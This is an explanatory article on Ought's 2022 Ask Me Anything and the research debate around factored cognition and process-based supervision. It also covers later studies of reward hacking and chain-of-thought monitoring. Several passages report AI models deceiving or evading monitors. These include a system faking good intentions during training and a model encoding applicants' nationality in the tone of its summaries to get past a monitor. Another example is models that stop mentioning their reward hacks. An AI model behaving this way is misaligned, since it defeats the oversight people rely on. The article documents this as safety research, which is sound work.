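# Ought's 2022 Ask Me Anything on the Effective Altruism Forum

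## What the event was and how Ought came to it

In August 2022 Ought, a nonprofit artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, took questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the Forum's members regard advanced AI as a serious danger to humanity. Ought worked on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, by building a research assistant called Elicit. Elicit found academic papers and answered questions about them through a series of small language-model steps that a person could inspect.

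In an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA), a format that came from Reddit, a host offers to answer whatever users ask. Other alignment groups had already held AMAs on the Forum. The EA Forum's *Ask Me Anything* index page lists one by Redwood Research in October 2021, with 49 comments, and one by Aligned AI in March 2022, with 17. Ought's AMA received 52 comments.

The idea came from Yonatan Cale, a software developer who replied to Ought's job advertisement in a Forum hiring thread and asked for a public AMA on behalf of himself and at least two other developers. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, opened the thread on 3 August 2022, at 17:24 UTC according to EA Forum's *Ought*, the site's index of posts about the organisation. Ought scheduled the session for 10 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 9 August, but said it might answer some questions earlier and others later in the week. It invited questions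 on almost anything, including its mission, its future plans and what it was like to work there.

Stuhlmüller (stuhlmueller) wrote most of the replies on safety, many of them to Cale, who raised a list of concerns and kept pressing them. Stuhlmüller also explained why Ought was building a product instead of working on alignment directly. Jungwon Byun (jungofthewon), the chief operating officer, answered questions about users, donations, collaborations and Ought's relation to effective altruism. Other staff added examples and technical detail, and a machine learning intern named Charlie answered a prospective applicant.

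### The ideas the answers relied on

Much of the thread requires familiarity with terms that Ought and its allies had been using for years. The central one is factored cognition, which means solving a complex thinking task by splitting it into small sub-tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the whole. In a simple case, one person splits a large multiplication into several smaller ones, gives each to someone who doesn't need to know what it is for, and adds up the results.

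Stuhlmüller set out a general version in a talk he gave in April and May 2018, published as Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018). Every question gets its own workspace. The person assigned to it can reply, write notes or ask sub-questions, and each sub-question goes to a different person in a fresh workspace. A budget limits how far the tree of questions can grow. Some material, such as a whole novel, is too large to copy into a question, so people pass along pointers that the next person can open as needed. Each person works for only a short time, perhaps fifteen minutes. This keeps anyone from building up an understanding they don't write down, so others can examine everything that shapes the final answer.

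Stuhlmüller narrowed the claim in notes he added later. He wrote that factored cognition is a research question about whether and how complex tasks can be broken into small, meaningful pieces. A favourable answer would not by itself produce a safe AI system, because someone would still have to specify how to use it to train one.

Iterated amplification is the best-known proposal for doing that. It comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board and gave it money. A person could answer a question with help from two assistants, each of whom could consult two more. One level of help makes a group of three, and *n* levels make 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, so a tree ten levels deep needs 2,047 people to answer one question. Christiano proposes stopping after the first level and training a model to answer as the group of three would. Copies of that model then form the next group of three,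 a new model learns to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. Adding helpers is called amplification, and training a single fast model to imitate the group is called distillation. If each model imitates its group faithfully, the tenth should answer roughly as the tree of 2,047 people would have, without anyone having to assemble the tree.

Much depends on that "if". Stuhlmüller said in 2018 that distillation in rich domains would need substantially better machine learning than was available then. In later notes, he also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because he thought imitation alone would probably not be competitive.

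HCH, a deliberately circular acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the ideal form of the tree, in which humans, or imitations of humans, answer a question by passing sub-questions to others like themselves. No one could run such a tree, but iterated amplification tries to approximate it, so anyone who doubts that the tree would be wise, or even competent, has a reason to doubt the training scheme as well.

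By 2022 Ought was making its case in terms of how AI systems are supervised. Outcome-based supervision trains or checks a system only on its final results, while process-based supervision trains or checks it on its individual reasoning steps. *The spectrum* (2022), an Ought essay from the April before the AMA, gives as one example a system that answers questions from the web. The outcome-based design is a single neural network that maps questions to answers. In the process-based design, engineers train separate networks to turn a question into search queries, extract relevant passages from the results and condense a long answer into a short one. Each network is trained only on human demonstrations or feedback for its own task. Ought places WebGPT, an OpenAI system, between the two because it has the separate stages but learned whatever search strategies led to highly rated final answers.

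End-to-end training is the extreme form of outcome-based training. It optimises a whole system jointly on one feedback signal and leaves the internal steps unspecified. Ought expected to need some end-to-end training, and thought most real systems would mix process-based and outcome-based approaches.

Process-based supervision depends on factored cognition because a supervisor can only judge steps that mean something on their own. Ought therefore described breaking long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. In the 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller had already drawn the same distinction in different terms, contrasting "external" supervision of a system's output with "internal" supervision of how it thinks.

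### From human experiments to a research assistant

One participant in the AMA asked how Ought and Elicit got started, but nobody replied. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was already funding Ought in May 2018. Its *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018) describes a new charity founded by Stuhlmüller, previously a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Stuhlmüller presented Ought's work in Berkeley and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that spring. *Jungwon Byun*, a short profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says Byun co-founded Ought in 2019, but that cannot be when Ought was founded.

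Byun joined Ought as chief operating officer (COO) in June 2019, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019). At the time of its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), Ought was looking for a COO and had an interim head of operations. By the end of that year it had considered about 60 candidates without filling the post. Byun's Forum profile gives her title as COO and describes Stuhlmüller as "Ought cofounder", a term he has also used for himself. Ought had been running experiments for a year before she joined, though "co-founder" may be a fair description of someone who came early and helped to remake a very small organisation.

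Those experiments used people because the language models of the time could not do the work. Ought wanted to know whether a group could solve a hard problem in pieces when no member saw the whole problem. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports about 100 participant-hours of trials in late 2018, divided between two web applications. In Mosaic, participants built trees of questions and sub-questions, mostly about reading-comprehension passages from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In Relay, which did not use a tree, one person worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, left notes and handed it to the next person.

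In March 2019 Ought switched from breaking up tasks to breaking up the work of checking answers, which it called factored evaluation. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide between two experts who had read an entire music review, one honest and one trying to mislead. Ought made the change partly for practical reasons. If an expert or a machine can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that skill from small pieces of work, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and it stopped the experiments at the end of the year.

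Ought's turn towards products was foreseeable from the start. When Open Philanthropy made its 2018 grant, it noted that Ought expected to become more empirical and more driven by applications as its research allowed. The first application was forecasting. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today*, published in October 2020, describes Elicit as a tool for people who predict one-off events, such as elections or new technologies, where there is too little past data for a statistical model. Users could break a question into parts, attach probabilities and notes to each, and see the implied curve. The software accepted overlapping or inconsistent entries and showed what they entailed. Ought planned to have machines gradually take over more of the thinking. Forecasting also suited its research interests. Predictions about the distant future provide little quick feedback for reinforcement learning,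 and a system that only imitates forecasters will probably not become much better than they are. Ought hoped that a system using factored cognition might.

Alongside Elicit, Ought wrote Ergo, a free Python library that linked forecasts to explicit models. The worked example on the project's code page, *Ergo*, forecasts Covid-19 deaths. The program fetches the crowd's forecasts of infections and of the fatality ratio from the prediction site Metaculus, multiplies 5,000 random draws from the two, and submits the result. Ought thought that good forecasting already had most of the parts it needed, including skilled forecasters and statistical software, but lacked the infrastructure to connect them.

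Ought later stopped developing the Ergo library. During the AMA, a programmer who had begun something similar asked why, and what Ought would pay to have Ergo maintained. Stuhlmüller replied that for many questions the bottleneck had turned out to be the research and reasoning that a good forecast requires, not forecasting infrastructure, so Ought had decided to concentrate on that. He offered no money for maintenance, but said anyone was free to build on the code, and that he would gladly spend a few hours sharing what Ought had learned if a successor attracted five or more regular users.

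The answer reverses the premise on which Ought had built Ergo, and evidence suggests it was more than hindsight. In the October 2020 essay, Ought had already called research the most time-consuming part of a forecaster's work and proposed using language models to find base rates and data. From December 2020, it added features to Elicit that ran on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, later recalled that Elicit was one of the first partner applications OpenAI listed, in December 2021.

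During 2021 Ought turned its forecasting tool into a tool for literature review. Researchers had told Ought that finding and digesting papers was their greatest difficulty, and the field of systematic review had an explicit, well-tested procedure for gathering evidence that engineers could copy step by step. Ought's progress report *Elicit* (April 2022) says that it had spent about seven months on the new workflow. It planned to move on to other kinds of research and eventually to reasoning in general. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (March 2022) describes the architecture as an application of factored cognition, which Ought had tested on volunteers in 2018.

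### The team that answered

Ought had ten people at the time of the AMA, about half in the San Francisco Bay Area and the others in New York, Texas, Spain and the UK. It was advertising for full-stack, devops and machine learning staff, a product analyst and an operations manager. The earlier notice in the hiring thread had also listed openings for designers and a recruiter, and in April Ought had said it was hiring for nearly every role.

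Ought's most pressing shortage came up when a reader asked whether it had any jobs in cybersecurity. Stuhlmüller suggested trying Anthropic and said the nearest thing Ought had was devops, the work of keeping software running reliably on its servers, where it was "really bottlenecked" and wanted introductions. The shortage mattered because Elicit was a public product, and each search set off a chain of model calls that somebody had to keep working.

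Someone planning to apply for an internship asked about the culture. Charlie, the current intern, replied that the job was enjoyable, that colleagues were friendly, supportive and very talented, and that many projects tested the limits of what machine learning could do, so ready-made solutions didn't help. An intern commenting on an employer's recruitment post is not a neutral source, but the remark about the work is specific enough to be useful to an applicant.

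Another reader asked, "Are you an EA org?" Byun described the staff without saying whether the organisation itself was one. Effective altruism was an important part of who some of them were, others had only recently heard of it, and she thought everyone at Ought cared about being effective and altruistic. Much of Ought's money came from funders in or close to the movement, but it had no formal collaboration with an effective altruist organisation at that point. Its contact was mostly with individual researchers whose working habits it studied, and Byun said people at the charity evaluator GiveWell and at the Happier Lives Institute had been especially helpful.

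## Ought's case that supervising reasoning steps makes AI safer

Yonatan Cale's first question about safety was "why do you think this won't kill us all?" Ought's stated mission was to automate and scale open-ended reasoning, and Cale said that an AI able to plan its way through vague, complicated problems was exactly what people like him feared.

Stuhlmüller replied that the danger was a system that plans well when nobody knows how to direct its planning towards what people want. He presented Ought's work as a way to avoid building such a system.

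His first premise came from an essay by Ajeya Cotra on how an AI takeover could come about. Cotra assumes that developers will train a system end to end on one feedback signal, usually ratings from people. A system with good intentions and one that fakes them during training would earn the same score, so the signal cannot distinguish them. Ought had raised a related worry in its April 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on stand-ins that reward results for seeming good. Ought expected that a capable enough system would eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that were the easier way to a high score.

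Joint training also makes the parts of a system hard to interpret. Ought's example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without training on human games or having the rules hard-coded. MuZero's three networks are trained together to predict rewarding moves, so the one that looks like a model of how the game unfolds need not represent the game in a form a person could understand.

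Stuhlmüller's second premise was that parts can be smaller, more transparent and easier to verify when developers don't optimise them jointly. He called the result "interpretability-by-construction". Interpretability researchers usually try to work out what a finished network has learned. Ought wanted to build larger systems from small models whose function people already knew. Trust in the whole system would then rest mainly on reasoning about its design, and less on its past performance. Ought argued that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in this way because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

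He repeated Ought's concession that some end-to-end training was unavoidable, calling it machine learning's "magic juice", but thought that even a small reduction would help. Cotra's worry still applies to whatever part of the system learns from final results, so the design's safety is a matter of degree. The argument also works only if hard questions can be answered by breaking them into pieces, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted.

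Cale assumed the danger was real without discussing it. Another participant questioned it and asked Ought for a point-by-point response to *Superintelligence: the idea that eats smart people*, a talk sceptical of such fears, but nobody replied.

### From a clinical trial to a single paragraph

Cale asked what a sub-model, the model that handles one small step, would do. Ought gave the example of a question a research assistant might face, "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting which treatment, so the question divides into one about the participants and one about the researchers. The question about participants divides again, into whether the trial had a placebo and whether people knew if they were in the placebo group. To find out whether the trial had a placebo, the system finds the paragraphs about placebos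 and checks whether each one reports that the trial used one.

At this level, a sub-model receives a single paragraph and a single question. It returns a confidence level and marks the phrases most relevant to the answer. A person can read the marked phrases in a few seconds and see whether they support the answer. Someone who doubts the overall verdict can follow the tree down to the step that went wrong.

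The same person can criticise the tree itself. A trial that compares two active drugs can blind everyone without a placebo, so a system that treated a missing placebo as proof of an unblinded trial would go wrong even if every sub-model answered correctly. That mistake would be visible in the list of questions. Omissions are harder to catch, because if the search step misses the one paragraph that describes the blinding, all the later answers may be accurate for the paragraphs they cover, and the checker will find the gap only by reading the paper.

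Cale wondered whether researchers cared about such questions. Ought said they cared very much and spent a large share of their time judging the strength of evidence. In the essay, it had sketched where such judgements fit, using the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. That person clarifies the question, searches for papers, and discards any study that is irrelevant, is not a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, or has too high a risk of bias. The person then combines the remaining studies into an answer or, if none remain, relaxes the question and searches again. Ought admitted that this was "far from a great process".

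### Misaligned parts and a misaligned whole

Cale's main objection was that the sub-models might themselves be misaligned. He guessed Ought would reply that the sub-models ran only briefly, or that people would supervise them. But he asked why, if either measure could make a small black box safe, it wouldn't also work on one large black box.

Ought's reply relied on the common distinction in alignment research between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the training signal rewards what people really want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues what the signal was meant to reward or some other goal that earned the same reward in training. On inner alignment, Ought argued that a smaller model is less likely to be scheming unnoticed and is easier for interpretability researchers to examine. On outer alignment, it argued that a narrow task is easier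 to specify, and that developers can collect plenty of feedback on examples like those the model will handle in use and can attack the model to find its weaknesses.

Ought answered Cale that the same precautions work better on a small model with a narrow job. That is plausible for a model that reads one paragraph about placebos, but less plausible for the hardest steps, such as deciding how to divide a question nobody has divided before. Ought counted task decomposition as another sub-task and hoped the system would eventually do it itself, but a sub-model good enough to do that might not be small or narrow.

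Cale also worried that a system of well-behaved sub-models might be extremely effective at a task but carry it out in a way nobody intended. No one from Ought answered this directly. The closest thing to an answer is the essay's condition that people, or systems people already understand, must know each component's role and have reasons to think it will perform that role. This condition covers how the components fit together as well as the components themselves, but it doesn't ensure that the top-level question was the right one to ask.

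Cale then offered a simpler defence of Ought, that Elicit only gave advice. If that were enough, he said, one could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and just never let it act. Stuhlmüller rejected this defence, writing that for an AGI there isn't much of a distinction between giving advice and taking actions, and that Ought's long-run case didn't depend on one. In the meantime, he thought it was better to focus on tools for reasoning, which could help people work out how to manage a precarious situation.

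Ivan Vendrov had raised a different objection in a comment on the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. He doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thought he could probably predict the failures of a machine learning system much better than those of an equally capable program of several thousand hand-written lines, if he knew what outcome the system had been optimised for and in what environment. Either could fail badly on inputs chosen to break it, he argued, but such inputs are probably easier to generate automatically for the learned system, and so easier to guard against. He concluded that people might do better to spend their limited supervision time on specifying outcomes well.

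Vendrov's comparison is a fair warning that being able to read each part of a system doesn't mean understanding the whole. Programmers can read every line of a large program and still miss what the lines do together. His confidence about outcome-trained systems is less well founded. Knowing the training objective helps predict behaviour in conditions like those of training, but someone replying in the same discussion warned that such a system might behave differently in other conditions. Cotra's scenario is an extreme case of this, because a system that fakes good intentions gives no sign of it until conditions change.

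### Misuse and acceleration

Ought said it wanted AI to be more helpful for research, forecasting and planning than for persuasion or military robotics. Cale replied that open-ended reasoning would also help with persuasion and military robotics. Ought answered that any tool has some unintended uses, but is unlikely to be as useful for them as a tool made for the job. Cale agreed about tools in general, but said "high-quality reasoning" is close to the most general purpose a tool could have, so someone planning a military robot would be using it exactly as intended.

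Ought then accepted that misuse was a concern, but considered it more tractable than alignment because it resembles problems that people already deal with. Ought said it could monitor and restrict use, and that Elicit's reasoning tools could help judge whether a given use was a misuse. It acknowledged that the problem might eventually take a lot of resources. Cale asked whether Ought would reconsider the whole direction if it couldn't monitor and restrict use. The stored thread contains no reply. The question was a good one because Ought could monitor the users of a service it hosted, but it also hoped that others would adopt its approach, and it would have no control over what they did with it.

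Another participant asked whether speeding up technology is good in general, and whether Elicit would meaningfully accelerate research into AGI capabilities. They were very uncertain about this and expected it to weigh heavily on their decisions. Nobody replied to this question either. Cale had also asked in passing whether Ought believed it wasn't advancing capabilities relevant to AGI, but Stuhlmüller's answer dealt only with advice and action.

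In the essay, Ought expected AI to improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention, persuading them in short conversations or designing toxic molecules. It expected slower progress on decades-long forecasts, policy and alignment research, where outcome data is expensive or doesn't exist. Splitting those long tasks into short ones that people could demonstrate and judge would let AI help with them too. This is a reason to change which tasks AI is good at, but it doesn't settle whether, or how much, a tool that helps every researcher read faster also helps those building more powerful AI.

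### How the bet on training methods has fared

Ought knew that the field might move towards end-to-end training instead. It conceded in its essay that training a whole system end to end will almost always improve any single measure of performance, and that this makes the parts lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing had both started with structured systems and then abandoned them for end-to-end ones. Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems might protect themselves, with one component proposing changes and another rejecting any that blurred the parts' roles. Vendrov asked why the people running such a system would include that rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. He thought lower cost was a more likely reason for modular designs to survive, since one general vision network could serve many different robots.

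DeepMind published the first thorough experimental comparison of the two approaches three months after the AMA. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) credited Stuhlmüller and Byun with the framing. The test wasn't wholly independent of Ought, whose essay had credited Jonathan Uesato with some of the ideas. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school arithmetic problems. The process-based version imitated complete human solutions, while the outcome-based version learned by reinforcement from whether its final answer was right. Each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a separate reward model trained to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions that had reached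 the right answer.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Outcome-based | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two methods were nearly equally accurate on final answers, and the outcome-based one needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, while the other needed hundreds. The methods differed in their reasoning. When calculating how many face masks a man uses in two days, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12. The step-error figures are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7%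 if only one did.

One result complicates Ought's case, because it suggests that outcome labels can bring much of the benefit of process labels at far less expense. The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model cut the outcome-based system's rate of faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from this, because in arithmetic a bad step rarely leads to a good answer. In other settings bad steps may produce good results, as when a system manipulates its users and they report being more satisfied.

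OpenAI obtained a stronger result on harder problems in May 2023. Its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compares two reward models as judges of many candidate solutions to each problem in a mathematics test set. The one trained on step-by-step feedback picked solutions with correct final answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said it didn't know whether the finding would hold outside mathematics. Both experiments applied feedback to the written steps of one large model, which is a weaker form of what Ought proposed, and neither tested an assembly of separate sub-models.

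Ought had hoped that impressive results of this kind would shift the field's tastes, but the field mainly moved towards training on outcomes. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which form their own chains of thought, in mid-2023. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and that the Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a published recipe. The recipe uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Reasoning models are now a standard part of new releases.

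Their success also weakens Ought's argument about tasks without feedback. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Huan and colleagues found that this kind of training on mathematics transferred to other domains better than imitation did, while Cheng and colleagues found the transfer uneven. If skills learned on checkable problems transfer even partly to uncheckable ones, developers have less need to break those into steps that people can judge.

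The safety half of the argument has held up better, and the clearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They concentrated on hacks that need several steps, with an early action setting up a later payoff. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of action *a* in situation *s* is

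*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards,

usually with a discount for rewards further off. Credit for a good final result therefore flows back to every step that helped produce it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *approval*(*s*, *a*).

The approval term is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action will help later. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps looked sensible to the overseer beforehand.

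One of the experiments closely resembles a small decomposed system. A Gemini model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant it should accept favourably, but described the same figures as a cause for concern when an otherwise identical applicant was English. With MONA, the model made the best decisions it could without nationality, and changing the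 nationality on an application made no difference.

Every word that passed between the two steps could be inspected, but inspection failed because training had optimised both steps for a shared result. This strongly supports Stuhlmüller's premise about joint optimisation and shows that readable steps are not enough by themselves. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues froze the model that made the decisions and trained only the summariser, rewarding it according to how those decisions turned out. The hidden signals came back. Designers who train sub-models separately can therefore still lose the benefit if they grade any of them on what the finished system achieves.

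MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Limiting a system to plans that people approve in advance also makes it unlikely to find moves like one by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled experts but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues offered MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

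Developers now also read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than watching only what a model does. This practice has led OpenAI away from its 2023 method. OpenAI now aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough pressure on the written reasoning would make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. After discovering that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability but repeated that it aims to avoid such grading.

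Google has measured such an effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run that trained on the chain of thought. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the written reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in the solutions became more common. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google took this as evidence that direct pressure on the thoughts had made the model stop mentioning its hacks. The comparison covers only the mentions, so the rise in hacking may have had another cause. An important difference is that Ought aimed to remove the incentive to hack that comes from training on final results, but the finding counts against simply adding step-by-step grading to an outcome-trained model.

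Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not preserve it either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to a list of known threats to monitorability. The list also includes training on the graded answer, which can alter the reasoning because the same model usually produces both. Ought's separate sub-models would avoid this second problem.

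Uesato and colleagues had cautioned in 2022 that written steps need not reflect a model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen inside the network. Better models can do more of this unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes of architecture improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor by their chains of thought as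 they grow more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence on unwritten reasoning and reached the same conclusion.

The trend affects sub-models as well. In its essay, Ought argued that the risk of inner misalignment is greatest in models that can hide extensive knowledge from people, and proposed limiting the computation and memory inside each part. A newer, more capable model at one step of a decomposed system gives better answers, but it also does more reasoning that never appears in the text passed to the next step.

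## Whether thinking can be split into small pieces

Shortly before the AMA, John Wentworth attacked factored cognition in a LessWrong post called *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*. Byun invited the post's readers to the AMA and linked to the post in the AMA thread, where one participant found it uncharitable but interesting. Wentworth had warned that the post was deliberately one-sided and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He was publishing his intuitions so that people could argue about them directly.

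Wentworth's main evidence was ordinary working life. Companies constantly divide thinking among people who each see part of a problem, and they have strong financial reasons to do it well. Yet he thought anyone who had worked at a firm of more than a dozen people knew how badly it goes. He expected a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows contract law to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also an expert in the law. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and saw no reason it would avoid the faults of finite ones. He rejected the defence that everyone in the tree would be trying to help, because most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. He thought organisations mainly lack coordination and clean boundaries between jobs.

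A commenter who had worked on hardware teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the project. For example, the best fix for a laser problem may be a different algorithm, and someone has to know enough about both to notice. The commenter expected a project to collapse if it replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

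Wentworth accepted that some problems split well, and cited production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argued that alignment needs nearly all problems to split, because the plan is to divide each one into parts, then divide the parts, and so on. One sub-problem that people can't divide without missing a crucial consideration could ruin the result. As an illustration, if 99% of sub-problems divided cleanly and failures were independent, a project with 200 sub-problems would avoid any failure only about 13% of the time.

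That standard suits a scheme like HCH, which relies on splitting for everything. Ought needed less from splitting because it never expected to avoid end-to-end training entirely. If a sub-problem was hard to split, Ought could give it to one larger model and accept that this part would be harder to inspect.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Wentworth also argued that Ought had already tested the idea on people and that it had failed. In 2019 he had asked Christiano what he would do when the experiments didn't work. Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, and according to Wentworth, he had done so by 2022. A participant in the relay experiment had told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

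The published record is more mixed. Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment from September to November 2018 and wrote it up with Owain Evans, a researcher who worked with Ought. The experiment used problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier notes and code, and add something useful. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

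The 103 volunteer programmers spent a combined 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would have been enough for one person to finish many of them. But the work was unevenly spread, and 15 problems had chains of five players or fewer, so each of those received at most 50 minutes.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code wrongly marked the first digit of a number as "False", and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The program had grown too complex for anyone to find the bug easily in ten minutes. On another problem, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. One participant remembered ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. The participant also remembered making good progress when the previous player had left a clear next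 step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full problem.

Goldhaber and Evans wrote in their summary that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone. When discussing the results, however, they declined to conclude that it is much less efficient, because they had not compared the two rigorously and experienced players might have developed better ways to divide and hand over work. They mainly concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at these puzzles. Goldhaber later added that the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the result. The relay was also an imperfect test of Ought's main proposal, because every player could see the whole problem and nobody had to organise the work as a tree.

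### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought used trees of claims in an experiment it published in January 2020. It asked experts to read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write one claim about each that was either very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert supported the claim, true or not, with sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

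The judges had not read the review and saw each step without the others. Some judged how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations. Others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming the sub-claims were true. If the judges found even one step implausible, the method rejected the whole claim.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of 51 claims. Ought then analysed the 49 trees for which it had at least four judgements of every step. With two layers of argument and the most favourable scoring rule, the results were:

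| | Method accepted the claim | Method rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

The method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, for a precision of 0.91. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims, for a recall of 0.42. It judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, for an accuracy of 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

The scoring rule mattered because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought had to choose which judgement to use, from the most sceptical to the most generous, and how high it had to be for a step to pass. The first row below shows the favourable rule, which in effect used the most sceptical judge. The other rows show alternatives Ought also reported.

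| Judgement used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Under either of the last two rules, four in ten accepted claims were false. Ought picked the favourable rule after seeing the data, so a new set of reviews would probably have given worse results. The experiment also did not show that a second layer of argument helped. Trees with one layer reached an accuracy of 0.65 under their own best rule, which differs from the two-layer result by about two trees. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because factored cognition depends on larger trees handling harder questions.

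The mistakes support the hardware engineer's complaint. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but meant immature people in their twenties. Ought noted that a false claim could have a probability above 0.6 given a quotation but below 0.1 given the whole text. The clues that corrected the impression were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not fit them into a quotation of about 200. Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals that included explanations, but had not yet tried either.

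### How copies of an AI might differ from a bureaucracy

The relay result did not change the view of Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, because he had predicted it. Before anyone played, he had guessed that one of the problems would take more than 250 person-hours, or 1,500 turns. He thought half-hour turns would have gone much better. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he gave several reasons why human organisations might be a poor guide to AI systems.

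Shah thought typical bureaucrats don't share their organisation's goals, and that identical copies of one AI would have less office politics. Wentworth replied that most such proposals use imitations of humans, and that harmful selection can happen even when everyone means well. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message were persuasive, each level would pass it up. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top, whether or not they were true.

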